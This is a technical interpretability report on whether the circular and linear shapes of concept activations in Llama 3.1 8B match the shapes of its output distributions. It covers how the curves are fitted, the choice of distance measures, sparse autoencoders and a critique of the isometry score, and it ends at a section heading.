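# Shared geometry of activations and output behaviour in concept representations of language models

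## What it means for a concept to have the same shape inside and outside the model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It does this in stages, and each stage produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions. When the texts concern related things, the points often form a recognisable shape. For example, the points for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a loop. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, have found many such shapes, but it is much less clear what the shapes do for the model, if anything.

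Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that a model's output probabilities for the seven days lie around a loop, as its activations do. They argued that both loops reflect one conceptual structure. That claim can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others.

### A weekday question on its way through the model

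Wurgaft and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, for most of their language experiments. When given the question "What day is four days after Monday?", the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through the layers in turn. Each layer computes an update, partly by moving information from one token's position to another's, and adds it to the vectors. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The 4,096 numbers in the stream at one token's position after a given layer, such as layer 28, form an activation vector, which is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

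After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, then rescales the scores into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one. For the question above, most of the probability should land on Friday, and the rest goes mainly to its neighbours, Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues keep the seven weekday probabilities and pool everything else into an eighth, "other". The output is therefore also a point, with eight coordinates instead of 4,096.

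Seven starting days and offsets of one to seven days make 49 questions, seven for each answer. The activation *centroid* for Friday is the average of the activation vectors for the seven questions whose answer is Friday, and the behaviour centroid is the average of the output distributions for those questions. Doing this for every day gives seven points inside the model and seven outside it. The *activation manifold* is the smooth curve through the activation centroids, and the *behaviour manifold* is the smooth curve through the behaviour centroids. The *concept domain* is the days of the week together with a notion of which days are near each other.

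### Around the curve or straight across

A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close. A small piece of a curve looks like a line, and a small piece of a globe looks like a plane. Locating a point on a sheet of paper takes two numbers, but if the point is known to lie on a particular circle, its angle is enough. That angle is an *intrinsic coordinate*, a position along the manifold itself.

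The distance between two points on a curve can be measured along the curve (*arc distance*) or in a straight line (*chord distance*). If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.90 apart by arc and 0.87 by chord, so the choice hardly matters. Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart by arc and 1.95 by chord. The arc distance has tripled, in step with the number of days, while the chord distance has only a little more than doubled. The straight line from Monday to Thursday also leaves the circle, and its midpoint is 0.22 from the centre, where no day lies.

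Real activations are less tidy than this. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted weekday and month representations from Mistral 7B, another open model, in three dimensions; earlier plots had shown two. The ring that had looked flat weaves up and down in the third dimension. When a curve doubles back on itself, the straight-line chord between two points can be short even though the arc along the curve is very long.

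### Distance as similarity

The idea that such distances might be meaningful comes from psychology. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, placed stimuli in a "psychological space" where the distance between two stimuli determines how likely a response learned to one is to carry over to the other. That likelihood falls approximately exponentially with distance. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based a general theory of concepts on geometry in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* (Gärdenfors, 2024) defines a conceptual space as one or more domains, such as colour or taste, together with a distance function that represents similarity. In the colour domain, for example, the distance from orange to yellow is smaller than the distance from orange to blue.

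Weekdays are an awkward case for such a theory because there are only seven of them, with no obvious value halfway between Monday and Tuesday. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) gives even a domain of separate items a rudimentary geometry by counting the steps along the links between them. On an evolutionary tree, for example, rats are closer to whales than fish are. The links between weekdays form a cycle. If the days are numbered 1 to 7, the distance between days *i* and *j* is the smaller of |*i* − *j*| and 7 − |*i* − *j*|, which puts Sunday one step from Monday instead of six. Modell and colleagues formalise this idea by defining a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between them. The definition covers both separate points and continuous curves, so it leaves open which of the two a model has.

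People's errors follow the weekday cycle too. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015), in *Mental Representations of Weekdays*, found that people who are wrong about what day it is mostly pick a day next to the true one. Psychologists commonly build similarity spaces by applying statistical techniques to similarity judgments or to the probabilities of confusions like these, as *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* describes. A language model's next-token distribution gives confusion probabilities directly. Psychologists have to infer the inner space from behaviour, but with an open language model, researchers can also record the activations and check the inferred space against them.

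### From one direction per concept to a circle

Most work on the inside of language models started from a simpler picture than a curved space, the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits this 2022 wording with popularising the term: "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". There might be one direction for "this text is in Arabic" and another for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the further an activation reaches along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis also suggests that one can control the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version is very hard to refute, whereas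 a single counterexample is enough to refute the strong one.

The weekday circle was such a counterexample. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and looked at what each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, one group placed the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. A circle takes two dimensions, but it is a counterexample only if those two are inseparable. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Real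 data meet this definition only to a degree, and on a measure combining both criteria, the weekday group ranked ninth among 1,000.

The circle contradicts only one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each concept has a single direction. It lies in a flat plane inside activation space, and Engels and colleagues are willing to call it linear in that sense.

They also tested whether the model uses the circle to compute its answer. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they took weekday arithmetic questions, replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token. The circle in these interventions therefore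 encodes the day in the question, Monday in the example. Wurgaft and colleagues study layer 28 and group activations by the day in the answer, Friday, so evidence about one circle does not automatically apply to the other.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of Wurgaft and colleagues' claim is that the days follow calendar order around both the activation manifold and the behaviour manifold. Testing this requires only the centroids. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) computed the shortest closed tour through the seven activation centroids, and it visited the days in calendar order for every curve they fitted. Seven points on a loop have 360 possible orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so this is unlikely to be luck. But order inside a model does not guarantee order in its answers. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, yet Engels and colleagues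 found that it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, where guessing would get about 7.

A stricter condition is that the arc distance between any two days on the activation manifold must be the same multiple of the arc distance between those days on the behaviour manifold, for all 21 pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a scaled isometry. Testing it requires measuring distances, and it can fail even when the days follow the same order on both manifolds. If Saturday and Sunday were almost on top of each other inside the model while the outputs spaced all seven days evenly, both loops would still run from Monday to Sunday, but their distances would not be proportional.

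Modell and colleagues found a case where the order matches but the spacing does not, though they compared activations with the calendar rather than with outputs. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 on one standard measure. But the years are not evenly spaced. Recent years take up more of the curve, and distances fit well only after one replaces each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1909. Checking only the order of the years would not distinguish this scale from one with equal spacing.

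The strongest claim is causal. Moving the activation along the activation manifold while the model runs should move the output probabilities along the behaviour manifold, from Monday through Tuesday to Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also claim the reverse, that a search for activations that make the outputs follow the behaviour manifold should lead back to the activation manifold. Comparing recorded distances cannot establish either claim, because the recordings come from a model that nobody has interfered with, and a shape can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U-shape that had no causal role. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the group's plain-language account, similarly acknowledges that a path through activation space could in principle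 produce messy and unrelated changes in the output.

A subtler failure occurs when activations move smoothly but the outputs change in jumps, and whether this happens for weekdays is disputed. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the outputs barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues intervene. If the outputs changed in seven equal jumps, the output distance between any two days would still be proportional to the number of days between them. Comparing centroids would then show a perfect match even though the outputs did not change gradually from one day to the next. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the curve between them is mostly a product of the fitting.

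The movement claim does not imply the distance claim either. As activations move from one day to the next, outputs could follow the behaviour manifold but move along it at an uneven rate, so distances in the outputs would not be proportional to distances in the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues defend both claims, and each needs its own evidence.

How useful the match is depends on which version of it holds. Output probabilities are usually easier to get than activations, particularly for commercial models whose owners keep the internals private. If distances correspond, researchers could sketch how a model arranges a concept internally from its answers alone, much as psychologists do with people. Controlling a model requires the causal version. Linear steering, the usual method, moves an activation in a straight line from one centroid to another, and Wurgaft and colleagues attribute its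 well-known side effects, such as incoherent text, to the line leaving the manifold. They propose that engineers look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. Weekdays suit this approach because the answer to the question is itself a value of the concept, so the outputs show the concept's structure. No single next token names refusal or sycophancy, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of such concepts could be inferred from behaviour at all.

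## Recovering the two manifolds from activations and from outputs

Researchers cannot observe a model's manifolds directly, so Wurgaft and colleagues construct two smooth curves from a finite set of prompts in a few simple steps. Some of these steps add structure to the curves that does not come from the data.

### The prompts

Wurgaft and colleagues wrote four sets of addition questions. Weekdays and months are cycles, while letters and ages are sequences with two ends.

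| Concept domain | Example, shortened | Amount added | Prompts | Answers | Prompts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | What day is four days after Monday? | 1 to 7 | 49 | 7 | 7 |
| Months | What month is four months after January? | 1 to 7 | 84 | 12 | 7 |
| Letters | Start at M and go up by two. | 1 or 2 | 48 | 24 (C to Z) | 2 |
| Ages | Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob? | 1 to 10 | 909 | 91 (10 to 100) | 10, or 9 for age 10 |

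Each prompt stops where the answer belongs, so the next-token distribution is the model's answer.

The last column gives the number of prompts averaged into each centroid. In the weekday set, the seven questions for each answer use every starting day once and every offset once. If the starting day has its own effect on the activations, that effect therefore adds the same amount to all seven centroids and cannot explain their order.

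The other sets lack this balance. December's seven questions start from May to November and January's from June to December, so the two answers share six of their seven starting months. If the activation at the end of the question still partly encodes the starting month, neighbouring centroids will be similar for that reason too. Neighbouring ages have the same problem, since they share nine of their ten starting ages. Each letter's centroid averages only two prompts, which removes little noise. Of the four sets, the weekdays give the cleanest evidence about the answer itself.

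### From activations to a curve

All the activations come from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the prompt. A weekday prompt ends with "A:", so these vectors come from the position just before the answer, such as "Friday". Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the concept's geometry. But a late layer is also close to the output, which is another reason to expect the two shapes to be similar.

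Wurgaft and colleagues next shorten the vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They keep 64 components for each task. This loses nothing for weekdays, because 49 points can vary along at most 48 directions, but it discards some variation for the 909 age prompts. They then average the shortened vectors for each answer to get the centroids.

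A cubic spline joins the centroids. Between successive centroids, each component follows a cubic polynomial in the intrinsic coordinate. Adjacent pieces have the same slope and curvature where they meet. Cycles get a periodic spline, whose last piece leads smoothly back to the first centroid. Sequences get a natural spline, which straightens out at its ends. Concepts with two coordinates, such as positions on a grid, need a surface instead.

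Wurgaft and colleagues make the spline pass exactly through every centroid. This is possible even for seven random points in any order, so the smoothness of the fitted curve is not evidence that the centroids lie on a smooth underlying curve. The fit also makes no allowance for noise, so an error in a centroid bends the curve and makes it longer.

The spline adds no new information between centroids, because every point on it is a weighted sum of the centroids, with weights that add up to one and depend only on the coordinates. The point halfway from Monday to Tuesday is mostly a blend of those two centroids, with smaller corrections from the other five. The procedure does not check whether the model ever produces an activation there.

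Gupta and colleagues checked whether activations from ordinary text fill the arcs between weekdays on the ring. They took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and recorded the activation at the weekday token. They used a third of the excerpts to find the subspace that contains the ring, then looked at where the other 32,799 fell. The activations formed seven clusters and did not fill the arcs between them. Swapping in all seven weekdays after the same opening words showed that context shifts the whole ring but does not rotate it. These results are good evidence that the arcs are empty when a model reads the name of a day. They do not test the case Wurgaft and colleagues studied, where the activations come from the position at which the model is about to produce a day it has worked out.

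### From probabilities to points

Wurgaft and colleagues add up the output probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, so "Monday" and "monday" count as one, then pool the rest into the "other" bin. Each output then has eight numbers for weekdays, 13 for months and 92 for ages. They average these lists of numbers for each answer to get the behaviour centroids.

Gupta and colleagues measured about 0.74 of the probability on the seven weekday tokens for these prompts, which leaves about 0.26 in the "other" bin. If that share is roughly the same for every day, it shrinks all the distances below by the same factor and preserves the curve's shape. If it differs between days, it bends the curve in a direction unrelated to the calendar.

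Averaging can also create a spread that no single output has. Suppose the model answers six of the seven Friday questions with Friday and one with Thursday, each time with complete certainty. The average is 0.86 on Friday and 0.14 on Thursday, the same as if all seven outputs had given Thursday a probability of 0.14. Friday's average activation also includes the one from the wrong answer, so such a mistake probably pulls both Friday centroids towards Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the output circle to sharply peaked distributions with the remaining probability on neighbouring days. The centroids alone cannot show how much of that remaining probability comes from hedged answers and how much from confident mistakes.

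The lists also need a distance. Wurgaft and colleagues use the *Hellinger distance*, which for two distributions *p* and *q* is

d(*p*, *q*) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)² ) = √( 1 − Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*) ),

where the sums run over all the bins. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. After taking the square root of every probability, one can treat the results as ordinary coordinates, and the Hellinger distance is then just the straight-line distance divided by √2.

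The square roots make small probabilities count for more. If a distribution changes by small amounts d*pᵢ*, the squared Hellinger distance between the old and the new version is approximately

⅛ · Σ (d*pᵢ*)² / *pᵢ*.

The sum is the *Fisher metric*, a standard measure of how easily two nearby distributions can be told apart from samples. Because each term is divided by *pᵢ*, a change of 0.001 adds about 22 times as much to the sum when the probability is 0.04 as when it is 0.90, and 180 times as much when it is 0.005. This weighting makes statistical sense because an event that becomes 20 percent more frequent is easier to notice than one that becomes 0.1 percent less frequent. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which is to map the objects of interest into a space whose distances are already trusted and carry those distances back.

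### A worked example with seven days

An idealised model might put 0.90 on the correct day, 0.04 on each of its two neighbours, 0.005 on each of the other four days, and nothing on "other". The square roots of the nonzero probabilities are 0.949, 0.200 and 0.071. For Monday and Tuesday, Σ √(*pᵢqᵢ*) is 0.423, so the distance is √(1 − 0.423), or 0.76. Most of the sum, 0.379, comes from the Monday and Tuesday bins, where the square roots are 0.949 for one distribution and 0.200 for the other. The sum is 0.212 for Monday and Wednesday, which gives a distance of 0.89, and 0.196 for Monday and Thursday, which gives 0.90.

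On the calendar, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but the chord distance between outputs is only 1.18 times as large. On a flat circle with seven evenly spaced points, the ratio would be 2.25. Chord distances between outputs saturate because they cannot exceed 1, and two sharply peaked distributions with different peaks are already close to that limit. The distances therefore show little beyond which points are neighbours.

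Measuring distance along the curve avoids the limit. Each step from one day to the next adds at least 0.76, so the arc distance from Monday to Thursday is at least 2.28.

The order of the days depends only on how the model distributes the 10 percent it does not assign to the right answer. The table compares the example with three variations.

| Correct day | One day away | Two days away | Three days away | Distance, 1 step | Distance, 2 steps | Distance, 3 steps | Spread in the ring's plane |
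|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 53% |
| 0.90 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 38% |

In the second row, shifting 0.3 percentage points per day among the least likely answers makes the gap between the two-step and three-step distances about five times as wide. In the third, the model is right just as often but spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers, so all 21 distances are equal and there is no circle. In the fourth, the wrong answers have the same proportions as in the first row, but the model is more confident, so the distances cluster near 1.

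The last column shows how much of the spread between outputs lies in the plane where the days form a circle in calendar order. PCA would pick out this plane if it holds more of the spread than any other. In the first row it holds half. Seven points can spread over at most six dimensions, so with no order at all, any plane holds a third, and the confident model in the fourth row is not far above that. A clean-looking ring in a two-dimensional plot can therefore leave out half or more of the differences between outputs, and a model that gets better at a task may lose its output circle without any change in how it represents the concept.

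### Keeping the curve on the sphere

The squared square-root coordinates add up to 1, so every output lies on a sphere of radius 1. A spline through the centroids in ordinary space would pass inside that sphere. In the example, the squared coordinates of the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Tuesday add up to only 0.71, but probabilities must add up to 1.

Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fit the spline in a flat, multidimensional space that touches the sphere at one point. They find this point by averaging the seven centroids and scaling the result to length 1. In the example, the point corresponds to a probability of one seventh for every day, and each centroid is 52 degrees away from it. They replace each centroid with an arrow in the flat space that starts at the touching point. The arrow points in the initial direction of the shortest path along the sphere to the centroid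 and has the same length as that path. The spline runs through the tips of the arrows. To turn a point on the spline back into an output, they start at the touching point, move along the sphere in the direction and for the distance given by the arrow to that point, and square the resulting coordinates.

The result is always a valid distribution, and the curve still passes exactly through the centroids. In the example, the point on the curve halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives each day a probability a little under one half. As with activations, the fit would be the same whether or not the model ever produces such a distribution unaided.

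### What the experimenter supplies and what the data supply

For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues group the prompts by correct answer, number the answers in their known order, use the number as the coordinate, and leave the ends of the curve open. Only the positions of the centroids come from the data. The order of the answers along the curve is therefore an input, but the data can still show how the centroids are spaced and how the curve bends.

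For weekdays and months, they also supply the grouping and the decision to close the curve. But they take the order from the activations. In the plane of the first two principal components, the centroids form a rough circle, and the angle of each centroid around the origin,

θ = atan2(PC₂, PC₁),

becomes its coordinate. The angles could have put Thursday next to Monday. They came out in calendar order, and this counts as a finding.

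Oozeer and colleagues, who wanted a method with fewer inputs, list three things that the analyst has to provide for the spline: class labels, an order, and a choice between closed and open ends. For the two cycles, the analyst has to provide the labels and the choice of ends, but not the order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on knowing how the values of each concept relate to one another, and write that a procedure that didn't need this knowledge would apply to far more concepts.

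Reading the order from an angle also depends on having prompts in which little varies except the answer. Gupta and colleagues used the prompt "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. Differences between hours accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the first principal component. The weekday ring was in the second and third components, so an angle computed from the first two would not have recovered the order of the week. In the plane of the second and third components, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees that even spacing would give.

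It matters which parts are inputs because arc distances depend on the order in which the curve connects the points. In the third row of the table above, the outputs have no order, since every day is 0.82 from every other. A curve drawn through them in calendar order would still make Wednesday about twice as far from Monday as Tuesday is, and Thursday about three times as far, but only because that order was used to draw the curve. Testing whether the outputs have an order of their own requires looking at the chord distances between centroids or at the probabilities themselves.

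The Manifold Probe, introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026), still needs the labels but not all of these inputs. It builds on ordinary linear probes, which predict a known quantity, such as a year, from an activation. The method learns which functions of the quantity the activations can predict linearly, and then the directions that encode those functions. The experimenter has to label each text with the year it is about but does not have to choose the form of the curve. In Llama 2 7B, the probe found manifolds for time and space, and steering along the time manifold influenced what the model wrote about years.

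### What sparse autoencoders capture and miss

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle, learn their dictionary from activations on ordinary text, without labels for concepts such as weekdays. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how well sparse autoencoders capture manifolds in general. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and say it remains open whether real representations meet the strict definition.

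One way a dictionary can represent a curved shape is compact capture, in which one small group of vectors rebuilds every point on the shape and the amounts of each vector act as coordinates. Two vectors could do this for a circle in a suitably placed plane. Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture is possible for a shape lying in *k* dimensions if some *k* dictionary vectors span those dimensions, the reconstruction error is low, and the cosine of the angle between any two dictionary vectors is less than 1/(2*k* − 1), which is one third for *k* = 2. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the vectors, and a trained autoencoder can do worse.

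The opposite of capture is shattering, where each part of the shape has its own vectors and hardly any of them are active together. A weekday circle would then appear as a Monday vector, a Tuesday vector and so on, and none of them would show that the days form a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues call the intermediate case dilution, where many vectors cover overlapping parts of the shape and no small group accounts for all of it.

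They first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They built 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, placed them in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point a sum of points from a few of the shapes. The autoencoders had 512 dictionary vectors. Capture worked best with about four vectors active at a time and got worse with fewer or more.

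Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 vectors. For each known shape, they picked the most useful vectors one at a time and measured how much of the shape these could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of vectors exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, then levelled off. This does not look like compact capture, and they conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds.

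The individual vectors respond to only part of a shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the company's plain-language account of the study, gives the example of a temperature scale, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade.

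For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle and noted which autoencoder feature was most active at each. The space split into regions belonging to particular days. One autoencoder design cut the space into wedges around the centre, while another divided it with straight boundaries. These regions may be a product of the autoencoders, which cut up temperature in a similar way even though temperature is continuous. The regions therefore do not necessarily support Gupta and colleagues' view that the model has seven separate weekday states.

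To get a whole shape back, one has to find out which features belong together. Grouping vectors that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail in both of the extreme cases. Vectors that jointly span a plane may be at right angles to each other, and vectors for different parts of a curve do not have to be similar either. Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active at the same time instead. They record every feature as on (+1) or off (−1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

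P(*s*) ∝ exp( Σ *Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ* + Σ *hᵢ sᵢ* ).

Here *hᵢ* reflects how often feature *i* is active, and *Jᵢⱼ* measures how strongly features *i* and *j* depend on each other after accounting for all the other features. A strongly negative *Jᵢⱼ* is as informative as a strongly positive one. For example, a Monday feature and a Thursday feature would rarely be active together, which is why they belong to the same circle.

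Five ways of grouping features were compared on three known shapes: colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often one feature is active given that another is separated the shapes most clearly. Similarity of direction did not separate them. This was a small test, with only three features per shape. Applied to a full dictionary without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as distinct groups. It also found a shape nobody had looked for, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

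This method can reveal that a shape exists, but it does not replace the spline. A group of features comes without an order or a coordinate, and somebody still has to plot the group and recognise what it represents. Bhalla and colleagues call their grouping a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, which blurs the groups. They also compared different autoencoders trained on the same activations. The dictionary vectors matched only weakly, but within a single known shape the different dictionaries produced very similar coordinate systems, which suggests that the shapes are more dependable than the features.

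### Learning the loop from distances alone

Oozeer and colleagues used the same weekday questions but did the fitting without labels. They wrote 21 paraphrases of each of the 49 questions and ran them through the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 1,029 activations, again taken at layer 28 and the last token.

Oozeer and colleagues' label-free method starts from a distance called PHATE. To compute it, they link each activation to its nearest neighbours, run random walks through the resulting network, and compare where walks from two points tend to end up. Two activations that are close in a straight line can still be far apart in PHATE distance if few links connect them. They then train an encoder, a small neural network that turns the 64 principal components of an activation into two numbers. They train it so that straight-line distances in the resulting two-dimensional map match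 PHATE distances, with more weight on nearby pairs. The training uses no weekday labels, no information about their order, and no requirement that the curve be closed.

The seven days still formed a closed loop, separately for each paraphrase, and so did the twelve months. The summer months sat closer together than the winter months. These loops are the best evidence that the activation loop is not a product of the spline, since this analysis did not use one. Oozeer and colleagues still helped the loop appear, because their prompts are all about weekdays and they chose two dimensions to leave room for a loop.

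The maps also preserve distances less well than the loops suggest. Across seven training settings, the correlation between the encoder's distances and the PHATE distances it was meant to reproduce ranged from 0.32 to 0.69 for weekdays. For months, it was 0.43 in the best setting and close to zero in the others. Such a map is reliable for identifying which days are neighbours, but hardly for measuring how far apart they are. Paths based on these encoders also affected the model's answers no more than straight lines did, so recovering the loop is not enough to control the model.

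Oozeer and colleagues obtained much better control from a second encoder, which takes the full 4,096-number activation and learns to place two activations as far apart as the Hellinger distance between the outputs they lead to. The experimenter has to list the seven weekday tokens but does not label any prompts. On weekdays, the encoder's distances correlated at 0.93 with the Hellinger distances it was trained on. Such an encoder can be useful for steering, but it learns the layout of activations from the outputs, so their agreement is built in and is not independent evidence that activations and outputs have the same shape. That evidence requires two curves from separate measurements, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' procedure.

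## Comparing distances in the two spaces, and what a high correlation shows

With one curve through the activation centroids and another through the behaviour centroids, Wurgaft and colleagues check whether days that are far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other. They express the match as a single number, the *isometry score*, and most of their scores are close to the maximum. For some concepts, however, two unrelated curves would score nearly as high, so a high score is weaker evidence of shared geometry in those cases.

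### The score and the results

To measure the length of the arc between two centroids, Wurgaft and colleagues divide the range of intrinsic coordinates between them into 150 equal parts, find the matching points on the curve, and add up the straight-line distances between consecutive points. These distances are Euclidean on the activation manifold, measured in the 64 dimensions that remain after PCA, and Hellinger on the behaviour manifold.

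The seven weekday centroids have only 21 arcs between them. To make the comparison denser, the paper adds points along the arc between every two centroids, four per arc for weekdays and one per arc for months and letters. It adds none for the 91 ages. The weekday comparison then also has 91 points, but they all depend on the same seven centroids.

Let *x* be the arc distance between two points on the activation manifold, and *y* the arc distance between the corresponding points on the behaviour manifold. The isometry score is the Pearson correlation of the two over the pairs of points,

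r = Σ (*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √( Σ (*x* − x̄)² · Σ (*y* − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if one distance rises in exact step with the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, they also correlated the behaviour arcs with straight-line chords between the activations.

| Concept domain | Activation arcs with behaviour arcs | Activation chords with behaviour arcs |
|---|---|---|
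| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from the arc scores that the two manifolds are approximately isometric. They take the lower chord scores as a sign that straight lines are the wrong way to measure distance inside the model.

### What unrelated curves would score

The arc distance from the first point to the third is the sum of the two steps between them, so points many steps apart get long arcs on any curve that visits them in that order. The calculations in this part were done for this report and do not come from Wurgaft and colleagues. They show how much a shared order can raise the score even when the spacings do not match at all.

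Take two curves through the same five points in the same order. The steps between neighbours are 1, 2, 1, 2 on curve A and 2, 1, 2, 1 on curve B. Wherever one curve has a short step the other has a long one, so the spacing is exactly opposite and the step lengths correlate at −1. The ten pairwise arc distances are:

| Pair of points | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
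| Curve A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Curve B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Both rows average 3. The squared deviations from the average add up to 24 in each row, and the products of the deviations add up to 21. The correlation is therefore 21/24, or 0.875.

With more points the effect gets stronger, because long arcs average out the differences between individual steps. Suppose the step lengths on the two curves vary at random and independently of each other, and let *c* be their standard deviation divided by their mean. The correlation between the arc distances is then roughly

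1 / (1 + *k c*²),

where *k* is about 2 for a loop of seven points, 0.85 for a loop of twelve, 0.11 for a row of 24 and 0.027 for a row of 91. If every length between 1 and 3 units is equally likely, *c* is 0.29. The expected scores are then 0.86 for weekdays, 0.93 for months, 0.99 for letters and 0.998 for ages.

Compared with these figures, the 0.999 for ages is almost no evidence that the spacing matches, and the 0.89 for months is lower than unrelated steps of this kind would give. The weekday and letter scores are higher than the baseline, so the steps on the two curves must either match or hardly vary.

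If the steps hardly vary, they match only weakly, since even steps can arise without any calendar structure. For example, neighbouring centroids are about equally far apart whenever all the centroids are, as in the earlier idealised model that spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong days. The step lengths would show whether the real steps match or are merely even, which can't be determined from the published scores.

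The isometry score can also be high despite a real distortion. If a model's activations spaced the years of the twentieth century logarithmically, as GPT-2's do, while its outputs spaced them evenly, the score would still be about 0.93.

### The pairs that the score leaves out

Wurgaft and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They excluded pairs of points that lie on the same arc between two centroids, arguing that the distances between them are pieces of that arc and would inflate the correlation "by construction".

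Taken literally, the rule would leave no distances to correlate for letters and ages, because any two points on an open curve lie on the arc from its first centroid to its last. The rule presumably applies only to points created for the same pair of centroids, which would remove the most obvious overlaps but keep many others. For example, a point on the arc from Monday to Thursday and one on the arc from Tuesday to Friday can both lie between Tuesday and Thursday, so the distances from Monday to each of them share a stretch of the curve.

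The five-point example shows that the exclusion does not help. If we add one point at the middle of each of the ten arcs, measured in steps, and assume that halfway through a step is also halfway along its length, the two curves with opposite spacing correlate at 0.93 instead of 0.875, with pairs from the same arc excluded. The correlation is also 0.93 if the ten original centroid pairs stay in. The extra points add more pairs that share an order but no information about the steps.

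### Why chords would do badly anyway

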